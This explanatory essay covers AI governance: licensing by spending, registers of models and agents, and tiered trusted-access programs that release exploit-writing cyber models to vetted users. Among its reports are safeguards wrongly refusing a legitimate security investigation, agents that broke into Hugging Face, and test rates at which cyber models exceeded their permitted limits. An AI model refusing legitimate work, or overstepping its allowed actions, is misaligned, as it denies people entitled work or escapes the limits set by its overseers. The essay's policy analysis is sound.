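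One argument for licensing developers starts from the premise that training computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering. It generally did better when it had longer to think, so some of its ability came from computation during use, which a limit on training computation does not count. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

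Training computation is also getting harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that failed. Some future models may keep learning while people use them, so training never clearly ends. Lawmakers could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

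Ball and Ramakrishnan have not found a better measure among a model's other properties. A law could apply to any model that shows a specified dangerous ability, but developers would then have a reason not to look for that ability.

The next premise is that some dangers don't come from any one model. A spy might steal an unpublished training method from a developer and use it to build a powerful model elsewhere. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to oversee them. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as a large one, even though none took much computation to train.

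Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that owns a very capable AI agent and a much weaker model. The company has withheld all unpublished information about biological weapons from the agent, but the weaker model has some of it. Testing either model alone could miss what someone might do with both, but an inspector of the company could ask who has access to both.

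The last premise is that companies change more slowly than their models do. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording for a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on relevant research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. A legislator without technical training can follow a spending threshold more easily than changes in how engineers train models. A high enough threshold also exempts start-ups and lets the regulator concentrate its few experts on the largest developers.

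Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide when a changed model counts as a new one, a serious difficulty for drug-style approval. A covered developer could report regularly on any new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models. Between reports, it would have to disclose decisions likely to make its systems much more capable or dangerous, whether or not it called the result a new model.

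Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A widely used AI system similarly depends on its developer to keep fixing new weaknesses.

These premises make a good case for deciding coverage by company. The claim about stability is the weakest, because a dollar figure also goes out of date. If the whole industry spends more, the rule will cover companies well behind the frontier, and if training becomes cheaper, companies that spend too little to be covered can build dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect legislators to revise a spending figure less often than a computing threshold, but they don't claim it would last indefinitely.

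They also do not propose licensing. They take no position on what the covered companies should have to do, and say they might disagree with each other about it. The possibilities they mention range from requiring companies to publish information about risky activities to regulating them like nuclear power plants, which need operating licenses and are continuously inspected. In between, a law could require each developer to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board.

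Someone could therefore accept everything Ball and Ramakrishnan say and still oppose licensing, because they show why a regulator should pay attention to the company, but not that the regulator can tell which companies to refuse.

### The law by December 2026

American states had begun to regulate large AI developers by December 2026, but the main state laws did not require them to get a license. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to a summary by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. As enacted, the law's full duties apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

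SB 53 is management-based regulation, since each developer writes its own framework and must then follow it. A developer that doesn't can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is small compared with the cost of delaying a major release, so the law probably relies more on publicity and companies' concern for their reputations than on fines.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to register. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. Neither law requires developers to obtain a license, and California's registry of AI auditors covers the auditors rather than developers.

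The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would license the organizations that check AI developers rather than the developers themselves. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with several colleagues in July 2026. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill. He explains that the licensed organizations would judge whether each very large developer's safety framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it properly.

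The bill's coverage resembles what Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. It would depend on how much a company invests in AI research, and larger developers would have more duties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Frontier developers would also have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks and report safety incidents (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

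Under an earlier draft of the legislation, the director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would license and oversee the verifiers, and every large developer would have to retain one, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *US Federal*. CAISI would then have to judge a few verifiers instead of every developer. But a developer that can choose its verifier has a reason to look for a lenient one, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The government could counter this by withdrawing lenient verifiers' licenses, if it can recognize a bad audit.

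The bill had not become law by the start of December. Democrats had won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan was rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte's support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that her version would override only less strict state laws. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

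### Dangerous models from small companies

A spending trigger does not cover a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT. They further trained a version of Meta's LLaMA on sample answers from one of OpenAI's models, according to Anderljung and colleagues. Later research suggests that this method doesn't match the larger model's abilities, but the experiment still shows that spending can be a poor guide to ability when a small group builds on what larger companies have already paid for.

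Licensing could lose much of its benefit if some companies don't need a license. In the earlier example of 50 models from careful developers and 50 from careless ones, suppose that half of the careless developers' models come from companies too small to need a license. If the regulator correctly refused all the other careless developers, 75 models would remain, of which 3.5 would be dangerous on average. The share of dangerous models would fall from 6% to about 4.7%, rather than to the 2% expected if all the careless developers were refused.

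A company might look small by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law can handle this. Banking regulators already treat companies under common control as one, and so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take the problem of genuinely small companies more seriously, and admit they have no very good answer to it. If a manageable number of smaller companies could build a particular kind of dangerous model, a separate rule could cover them, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Governments could restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but this would pose some risk to personal liberty, and its results would be doubtful unless other countries did the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would help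 no matter who built the model.

They still think the largest developers need their own rules, because the most advanced systems will pose dangers that others don't. This reply is strongest if a new ability appears first at a large developer and reaches small ones much later. The regulator could then learn about the danger from the large developer and use the delay to prepare. If small companies catch up within weeks, the regulator would have little time to act on what it learned.

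Legislators could also combine triggers, so that a company needs a license if it either spends a large amount or has a model with a specified dangerous ability. The second trigger would reach small companies, but someone would have to test their models. Companies would again have an incentive not to look for dangerous abilities, unless the government or an independent tester did the testing.

A rule that applies only to large developers would cover some risks better than others. Hundreds of millions of people may rely on a large developer's AI system, and few small companies could cause as much disruption if their systems failed, so the rule would cover most of that risk. But a small company might be able to build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and the rule would cover less of that risk as training became cheaper.

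## The case for registration without a judgment of safety

A government can require all AI companies to identify themselves and report what they have built, even if it can't yet tell which ones deserve a license. Supporters of registration would start with this requirement because they think officials know too little about frontier models to write good rules for testing or licensing, and could learn more from a register without much effort or expense.

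In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) treats registration as legal infrastructure that a government needs before it can regulate effectively. She borrows the term "legibility" from James Scott, who argued that modern states depend on being able to identify people and property. Early rulers mapped plots of land and imposed surnames so they knew whom to tax. Later governments set up registers of companies, vehicles and securities. Courts need registers too, because anyone suing a company has to know where to send the legal papers.

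AI models are unusually hard for governments to examine. A regulator who doubts a car's safety can buy one, crash it and take it apart, with published physics and engineering as a guide. An outsider can send requests to an AI model, but can't easily tell which version answered or whether the developer has changed it since. Most knowledge about the leading models stays inside the companies that train them. Hadfield points out that the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, disagree about the danger. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton want governments to act immediately, while Yann LeCun thinks their fears are ridiculous. Officials can't easily judge who is right when they see only what companies choose to publish.

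In July 2023, Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of large models. They suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose it because the government lacked knowledge of models beyond that point, and did not claim that danger began there. Their register therefore largely avoids the main objection to licensing and access control, which is that someone must first find out what a model can do.

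### What a record would contain

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out what developers would have to file. Hadfield co-wrote the paper, so it develops her argument rather than independently confirming it.

A record would identify the company and give the model's size, the computation used to train it, and the amount, type and sources of its training data. It would also describe the model's general design and purpose, the hardware, and the measures that protect the weights from theft. The developer would report any tests it had run and their results, and explain how it monitors for problems after release. The developer would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard.

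This keeps the burden low, but it also lets a developer truthfully report that it never tested its model for hacking ability. The register partly remedies this, because officials could compare the entry with those of competitors who did run the test and ask the developer why it had not.

McKernon and colleagues propose registering any model that meets at least one of several conditions, such as training with at least 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on data about certain dangerous subjects, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, the threshold would be 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. This lower threshold would cover some small, specialized models whose developers spend too little to need a license if licensing were based on spending.

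The study also proposes a way to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI described it and later grew to at least fifty. A developer could register such a family together and file a full new entry only when a version exceeded the previous best by, for example, 20% in size, training data or computation. The threshold is arbitrary, but a badly chosen one does less harm than it would under drug-style approval, because it results only in a missing or unnecessary form.

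Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public and check their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues concede that a model can cause harm before release, for example if someone steals it. They still set the deadline at release because a developer can't accurately describe a model it hasn't finished, and many experimental models never reach the public.

Most of the record would be confidential, as tax returns are. It could reveal trade secrets, where the data centers are, who has access to the weights, or how to get dangerous help from a model. The public could look up only whether a model was registered. But outsiders would then have trouble telling whether officials understood what they received. Hadfield wants the register's staff to become the government's experts on AI, which depends on hiring people who can interpret the entries.

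### How well the precedents fit

The securities register is perhaps the closest match among the older registers that Hadfield mentions. An American company that offers shares to the public must normally register the offering and disclose its finances and risks, but the Securities and Exchange Commission leaves it to investors to judge whether the shares are a good investment. If the contents of an AI register were secret, outsiders could not make a similar judgment, so officials would have to do more with the information themselves.

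The European Union's register of chemicals, known as REACH, shows how registration can lead to selective inspection. Companies must register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and supply safety and toxicological data. Authorities evaluate the submissions to decide which chemicals need closer control, and require special authorization for substances of high concern. REACH requires much more safety evidence than Hadfield would.

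Her pesticide example supports the argument less well. American law calls the procedure registration, but the Environmental Protection Agency has to judge a pesticide's risks before registering it. That is approval regulation, so its record is not evidence of what a register can do without a judgment of safety.

### Buyers who must check the register

Hadfield would enforce registration partly through customers. A business that bought access to an unregistered model would face a penalty, much as an employer does for failing to check that a worker may legally take the job. Developers who didn't register would lose sales, and foreign developers would have to register to reach the country's business customers. McKernon and colleagues expect this approach to work best between businesses, since prosecuting every member of the public who used an unregistered chatbot would waste public money. They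 suggest digital certificates like those that let a browser verify a website. Hadfield says a model's status could be checked each time a customer's software calls it.

These checks would also give the government what Hadfield calls an "off-switch". The government could suspend a model's registration, and business customers would have to stop using the model. It could do this if, for example, one developer reported a dangerous ability that its competitors had not yet looked for.

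The power to suspend makes this more than registration in Friedman's sense. An agency that can remove a model from the register because it is dangerous has a licensing power, even if it registered the model without question. It would also need evidence about the model to justify removing it. The advantage over approval is that developers could release models while the government was still learning how to judge them. The disadvantage, which Anthropic's draft bill shares, is that a dangerous model would stay on sale if the tests were uninformative.

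The switch would work poorly on downloaded copies of open-weight models. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the registration of a model it runs only for itself. She notes that open-weight models were too small to meet her definition of a frontier model, but that would change once someone released a large enough one.

### Registering AI agents

Hadfield would also register AI agents so that people could find out whom to sue, whereas the purpose of registering models is to inform the government.

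She uses a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an agent has to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent might commission market research, sign contracts with suppliers, set prices and hire people. If it broke a contract, the supplier would need to know who was responsible. That would most obviously be the person who gave the agent its instructions, but the supplier may be unable to identify them. This mattered less in mid-2025, when agents such as OpenAI's Operator still needed the user to enter a name and card number for each purchase.

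Company law solved a similar problem by requiring each business to register an address and name someone to receive legal papers, so a plaintiff doesn't have to trace the shareholders. Hadfield suggests that each agent could have a public identity linked to a person or company responsible for it. If legislators later let agents own property and be sued in their own right, the register would record each agent's assets and obligations. She adds that such agents would need assets or insurance to pay claims. Members of a private identity scheme can use it to settle disputes with each other, but a non-member harmed by an agent would need a public scheme.

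People dealing with an agent would have to check its registration, and an agent that broke the rules could lose it. Losing registration would be a serious penalty for an agent built to trade. It would do little to stop an agent that breaks into a computer network, because the agent can do that without anyone checking its registration. Software is also much easier to copy than a company or a car, so the law would have to say whether each copy of an agent needs its own registration.

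### Registers in Europe, China and New York

Several governments already require AI companies to register or submit filings, but they differ in what information they collect and whether officials can reject a submission.

| Scheme | What the company files | Can the authority refuse? | Penalty for not filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Notice that a model has met the criterion, normally 10²⁵ training operations, or will meet it | Not the notice, but it can reject a claim that the model poses no such risk | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
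| EU: database of high-risk systems | The provider's details, and the system's purpose and status | No, because a separate assessment decides whether the system complies | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China: algorithm and generative AI filing | The provider's name, the field of use and a self-assessment, plus a security assessment for public generative AI | Yes, in practice | Under the 2022 algorithm rules, a warning, then suspended updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
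| New York: large frontier developers | The company's names, addresses, owners and contacts | The law provides no such power | $1,000 a day |

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks after a model meets the criterion for systemic risk or the developer learns that it will. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before training ends, earlier than under the scheme McKernon and colleagues propose. Notification also brings the developer under stricter duties, including testing the model by current methods and reducing any risks found. The Commission can later ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine developers that refuse. The notices identify models for the Commission to examine under other parts of the act.

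The high-risk database is closer to a plain register. McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a contact directory. It covers AI used in fields such as education, law enforcement and migration. The duty to register systems in it had not taken effect by December 2026.

China's fines are trivial for a large company, so the threat of a delayed release matters more. Hadfield mentions a 2024 draft standard that she describes as governing the licensing of models. It required a model to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard question bank "correctly".

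New York comes closest to registration without a judgment of safety. The amended RAISE Act, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or has done so in the past five years. Each company renews its statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, and pays a share of the supervising office's costs. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

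The disclosure statement doesn't have to describe any models. Developers must publish information about their models under the act's other provisions, but the register itself contains little of what Hadfield wants governments to learn. It also covers only companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The state opened its portal in November 2026, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use it. Officials already knew about these companies, but the ownership records and named contacts could still save time in an emergency.

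A company that never filed would owe $365,000 after a year, less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), reads the act as also letting the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a missing statement and up to $3 million for later violations. A state spokesperson declined to tell reporters how the state would enforce the act against unregistered companies. McKernon and colleagues prefer fines proportional to revenue. They cite the $2.3 billion, about 4.6% of its revenue, that Pfizer paid in 2009 for promoting drugs for uses outside their registration. At that rate, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $23 million.

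New York is adding inspection as well. The Paypers reports that a new center at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review developers' safety frameworks. According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul is also considering a requirement for emergency shut-off mechanisms. None of these governments has relied on registration alone, so their experience can't show how well it would replace inspection.

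### What a register changes

A register can help officials respond after someone finds a problem, even if it admits developers of safe and dangerous models on the same terms and so cannot tell the models apart. Suppose an outside researcher discovers that training on a particular dataset gives models a dangerous ability. With a register like the one McKernon and colleagues describe, officials could search for other models trained on the same data and ask their developers to test them. Without it, they would have to ask every developer they knew of and rely on honest replies.

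The same record could help a court. A developer that told the government in March about a flaw could hardly claim in a lawsuit the following year that no one had foreseen the harm. Liability would still depend on other law, and New York's act gives injured people no right to sue for violations.

Recalling a model would be harder than recalling a car once people have downloaded the model's weights. A vehicle register lists the owners as well as the manufacturer, so the manufacturer can write to everyone who has a defective car. A model register lists only the developer, so it doesn't show who has downloaded the weights. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it from everyone without such a list.

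### Developers who stay off the register

One objection is that people who intend harm will not register. Supporters can reply that failing to register is itself an offense, and is easier to prove than building a dangerous model. In New York, the state would have to show that the company's revenue exceeded $500 million, that its model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that it developed or operated the model at least partly in the state. The state could use the office's own list to show that the company had not filed. The amount of computation might be difficult to establish without the company's records, but it has a definite value. Proving that a model poses a catastrophic risk would require the tests that registration is supposed to do without.

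Absence from a register can also be a warning if registering is easy. Suppose that 5% of the developers covered are hiding a serious danger, and that 40% of these register anyway, compared with 99% of the others. If officials find an unregistered developer, the chance that it is hiding a serious danger rises from 5% to about 76%. If registering is so burdensome that 20% of the harmless developers also stay away, the chance rises to only about 14%. This is a good reason to keep the form short and the fee low. Officials learn less from finding that a developer is registered. In the first case, about 2% of registered developers would still be hiding a serious danger, and officials couldn't tell from the register which ones.

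These calculations apply only after officials have found the unregistered developer. A company that sells to other businesses is easy to find, and its customers have a reason to report it if they face penalties themselves. A group that secretly trains a model for its own use has no customers to report it.

Most criminals would not need to train a model. A thief looking for flaws in a company's payroll software can use a registered model, and he would not appear in a register of developers even if every developer obeyed the law.

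## The case for deciding who may use a model

A developer that wants to refuse the payroll thief but help the company's engineer has to find out which of them is asking. Both would receive the same list of flaws, so knowing who employs them might help the developer tell them apart, while reading the list more carefully won't.

Checking users before answering them could let a developer help most honest users and few criminals. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 10,000 people ask a model for working attacks on a program, and 100 of them are criminals. If the developer answers everyone, it helps all 100 criminals, and if it refuses everyone, it turns away 9,900 people with honest reasons for asking. If it checks users first, and 90% of the honest ones and 5% of the criminals pass, it helps 8,910 honest users and five criminals. The share of criminals among the people it helps falls from 1%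 to about 0.06%.

The developer achieved this without getting any better at judging answers, but it also turned away 990 honest users. The whole benefit came from admitting 90% of honest users and only 5% of criminals. If 90% of the criminals had passed too, they would still have made up 1% of the people the developer helped.

Identity checks can also deter criminals who could pass them, because the developer would know their real names and could report them to the police.

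### From GPT-3 to trusted access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the general approach and explained why it works best when the developer keeps the model on its own servers. At the time, people who worried about the misuse of AI mostly debated which research results to publish. Shevlane thought that withholding information was a poor way to separate good uses from bad ones, because anyone who knows enough to run a model for a good purpose can usually run it for a bad one. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. The model was unusable as published, but anyone who found substitute code online could use it for any purpose.

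A developer that runs a model on its own servers can let people use it without giving them a copy. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms. The developer needs "use controls" that govern who may use the model and for what. It also needs controls that stop users from altering the model or building their own version, which would let them get around the use controls.

Some use controls are part of the software and others are procedures. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical texts from the training data or refuse access to anyone planning to use it for diagnosis. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had offered through its servers since 2020. Software companies needed OpenAI's approval to build products on it. OpenAI generally allowed uses such as extracting keywords, banned spam, and decided case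 by case on others, such as writing social media posts. It could also monitor how people used the model and block those who broke the rules.

OpenAI's GPT-3 rules focused on what a product would do. Shevlane also suggested giving different kinds of users different levels of access, and the main programs of 2026 do this for computer security.

### How OpenAI vets security researchers

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) says that safeguards against attackers had also obstructed honest work, the same problem as in the payroll example. Under the new program, individuals could verify their identity through an automated process, and security teams could ask to join an invitation-only program with more permissive models.

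In April, OpenAI added more levels of access and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security tasks. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that "cyber capabilities are inherently dual-use, so risk isn't defined by the model alone," and that risk also depends on the user and the level of access. The program is now part of Daybreak, a larger security effort, and since August its two main tiers have been Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's rules in late 2026 amounted to four levels of access.

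| Level | Who can have it | What they must show | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Nothing about security work | General models with ordinary safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults and organizations | Individuals verify their identity and secure their accounts; organizations describe their security work | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive tasks such as analyzing malicious software |
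| Daybreak Red | Businesses | Stronger verification and a separate approval | Models trained for security research, which can write attacks and help with authorized break-ins |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Red members | Another approval and a verified security setup | OpenAI's most capable security model |

An individual applying for Blue needs a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the right person is signing in. The key, which OpenAI began requiring in the autumn of 2026, makes a member's account much harder to steal. The applicant then completes an identity check, which does not guarantee approval. An organization may have to explain what security work it does, which tasks it wants help with, and which account it will use.

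OpenAI says it considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks, and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more broadly. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

After approval, the extra abilities stay off until someone turns them on, and an organization's administrator chooses which employees and projects get them. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't resell their access or build it into a product for their own customers. A Red member who uses the model to break into a stranger's network breaks the rules, even though the model might help.

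### What changes when a user is approved

OpenAI published two examples in May that show how a model's answer depends on the user's level of access. In the first, a user asked for a working attack on a publicly known flaw in React, software that many websites use. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered to help find vulnerable systems instead, but the version for approved defenders wrote the attack. In the second, a user asked the model to try that attack on a live server. The version for approved defenders refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for a smaller group, carried out the attack on a test server and took control of it.

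According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. The difference between the two models' answers therefore came mostly from OpenAI's decision about whom to trust.

The company later measured how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the results:

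- GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards completed 1.5% of the requests.
- The same model with Blue access completed 2.0%.
- GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red access completed 95.0%.

Blue access turns off the filters outside the model, but this made almost no difference here because GPT-5.6 Sol's training still made it refuse. Red members got answers because OpenAI had trained a separate model for them. These are the company's own figures for requests it selected, and they don't measure how much Blue helps with routine defensive work. They do show that Red depends heavily on vetting, since the model would refuse very few requests from a criminal who got in.

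OpenAI therefore continues to monitor members after approving them. It says its controls also include identity checks, account security, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. Organizations that use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API must connect from approved network addresses. In April, the company warned that its more permissive models might not be fully available to customers whose requests it doesn't store, or who reach the models through another company's platform, because it can see less of what they do.

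OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says the additional identification and information about professional use "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". They are meant to reduce it together with the company's other safeguards.

In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The members named in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) are mostly large banks and technology and security companies, such as JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and Cloudflare. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. According to Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, in November the company still said only that "thousands" of security professionals were participating.

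### Anthropic's smaller group

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, a week before OpenAI expanded its program. Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release widely. About 40 organizations were getting access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* mentions reports that the White House was encouraging banks to use Mythos to look for weaknesses.

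Anthropic selected its partners, while OpenAI invited anyone to apply and asked for more proof at each level. With 40 partners, Anthropic could consider each one individually and watch it closely, but far fewer defenders could use the model. Suppose a small group finds 500 serious flaws in widely used software and a larger one finds 2,000. Admitting the larger group might be safer overall even if it included a few criminals, provided that people fixed the extra 1,500 flaws before anyone exploited them.

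The companies' programs have since become more similar. In November, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved Red members at first and planned to include the rest within weeks. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) describes Glasswing as giving vetted users abilities that Anthropic's public models might block. Google's similar program, Fairwind, offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual security restrictions.

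In all three programs, the company that sells the model also decides who may use it. Shevlane points out that a government could set the rules instead, and compares this to laws that forbid shops from selling alcohol to children. Under those laws, shops check customers' ages to enforce a rule that legislators set.

### Checking who rents the computers

A developer can check only the people who ask it for access. Someone who trains their own large model or downloads one may avoid developers' checks, but they still need computers, which many people rent from cloud companies. Shevlane thought the principles of structured access could extend to the hardware used for training. Know-your-customer checks by cloud companies would be one way to do this.

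A cloud company can see how many chips a customer is using, but it may not be able to tell from the chips' activity whether the customer is training a model to help chemists or to attack power stations. The customer's name, location and method of payment could be more informative.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. The companies would also have to report any foreign customer's plan to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting duty. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021 and did not revoke at that time.

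A rule like this would cover large training runs better than everyday use. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, and the few customers who need that many are easy to spot. Running a small open-weight model may take only a computer the user already owns. The proposal's identity checks also applied only to foreign customers, so an American criminal could have rented computers without being checked.

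### Managed access to biological tools

Biologists use AI tools that predict the shapes of proteins or design new ones. The results can be dual-use, meaning that people can use them to help or to harm. A tool that predicts how a virus might escape human immunity could help a vaccine maker prepare for new variants, or help someone make the virus more dangerous. Under managed access, the developer checks people's identity, institution and purpose before giving them such a tool, or gives everyone the tool but restricts its riskiest functions to people it has checked.

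Developers can also share a tool's results instead of the tool. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Shevlane notes, DeepMind gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions of the virus's protein structures without letting them run the model. DeepMind has been less restrictive with AlphaFold 3, whose weights academic researchers can apply to use for noncommercial work. After sending the weights, however, DeepMind can't see how a researcher uses the model, so it has to rely on its initial decision to grant access and on the terms the researcher accepted.

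In biology, a check can also come later, because a harmful DNA sequence can't infect anyone while it is only a computer file, and many researchers order DNA from specialist laboratories. Shevlane uses these laboratories as an older example of structured access, because they have to screen orders for sequences that could be used in weapons. Cheaper machines that print DNA could let customers avoid this screening, so some scientists want manufacturers to build limits into the machines.

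Managed access may be hardest for the university laboratories that create many biological tools. A company like OpenAI can run a model on its servers and pay people to review applicants, but an academic group may have no money for either. Shevlane suggests a central organization that would host models for many developers and have experts decide which of a model's abilities each user may access.

### When checking users works

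The case for access control depends on developers being able to sort their users. This is easiest with established organizations. A developer can confirm within minutes that Cisco exists and employs security engineers, and Cisco has a reputation to lose if one of them attacks a stranger's network. Individuals are harder to vet. Max Justicz, a robotics startup co-founder and security hobbyist, told Fernholz that he joined Daybreak Blue just by uploading a photo of his driver's license.

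A driver's license can show who someone is but not what they intend to do. If the license is genuine, it mainly lets OpenAI report the person if they misuse the model. This might deter someone who lives where the police would act on the report, but not a hacker whose government protects him. The developer needs other evidence of a person's purpose, such as a job in security, permission from the system's owner, or a record of reporting flaws responsibly. Justicz had such a record, since he had previously found a flaw in the same software. Membership figures don't show how well OpenAI's checks separate people like him from criminals. Even a good check can fail later if a member shares access or someone steals an account.

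A related claim is that vetting users blocks less legitimate work than judging outputs, because filters that judge requests by their text can make serious mistakes. In August, many cyber defenders faced high refusal rates from frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate using advanced closed models. The models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer that had already vetted Hugging Face's security staff would have had good reason to answer their requests.

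A developer can also vet a user once, whereas it has to filter every request. If a security team sends 5,000 requests a month, one good decision about the team could prevent many wrong refusals. But OpenAI still monitors approved members and has to judge whether their activity looks like an attack. Access control therefore mainly reduces the harm from misjudging outputs, rather than the need to judge them. For example, the developer can let a suspicious request from a known bank proceed and ask the bank about it later, instead of refusing it.

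The checks don't remove the need to test models either, because an honest user's agent can still exceed its instructions. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that in one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its permitted limits 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Finally, the weights have to stay with the developer. Anthropic runs Claude and can investigate misuse, which helped it discover in 2026 that people had used the model in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts and reported them. A developer that had published the weights could not have done this. The condition also applies to rival models with similar abilities. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in Anthropic's own tests, the open-weight GLM-5.3, released in August,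 built complete attacks on flaws in Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

Supporters can answer that access control is worthwhile even if it lasts only a few months. OpenAI predicted in February that many models with strong hacking abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. It wanted defenders to have its most capable models first so they could fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. The researchers also developed working attacks for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many servers.

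Giving defenders a head start is a more convincing reason to control access than hoping to keep attackers out permanently, but it depends on how quickly people repair their software. If defenders find 500 flaws and install fixes for 400 before attackers get a similar model, the delay has prevented many attacks, but if they install only 50, attackers can still find the other 450 flaws.

### Researchers who don't get in

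The 990 honest users who failed the check in the example might include some of the people best placed to find flaws. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that large companies depend on. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that restricted access helps companies that can afford compliance contracts, while these volunteers have to deal with the flaws that automated tools find in their code.

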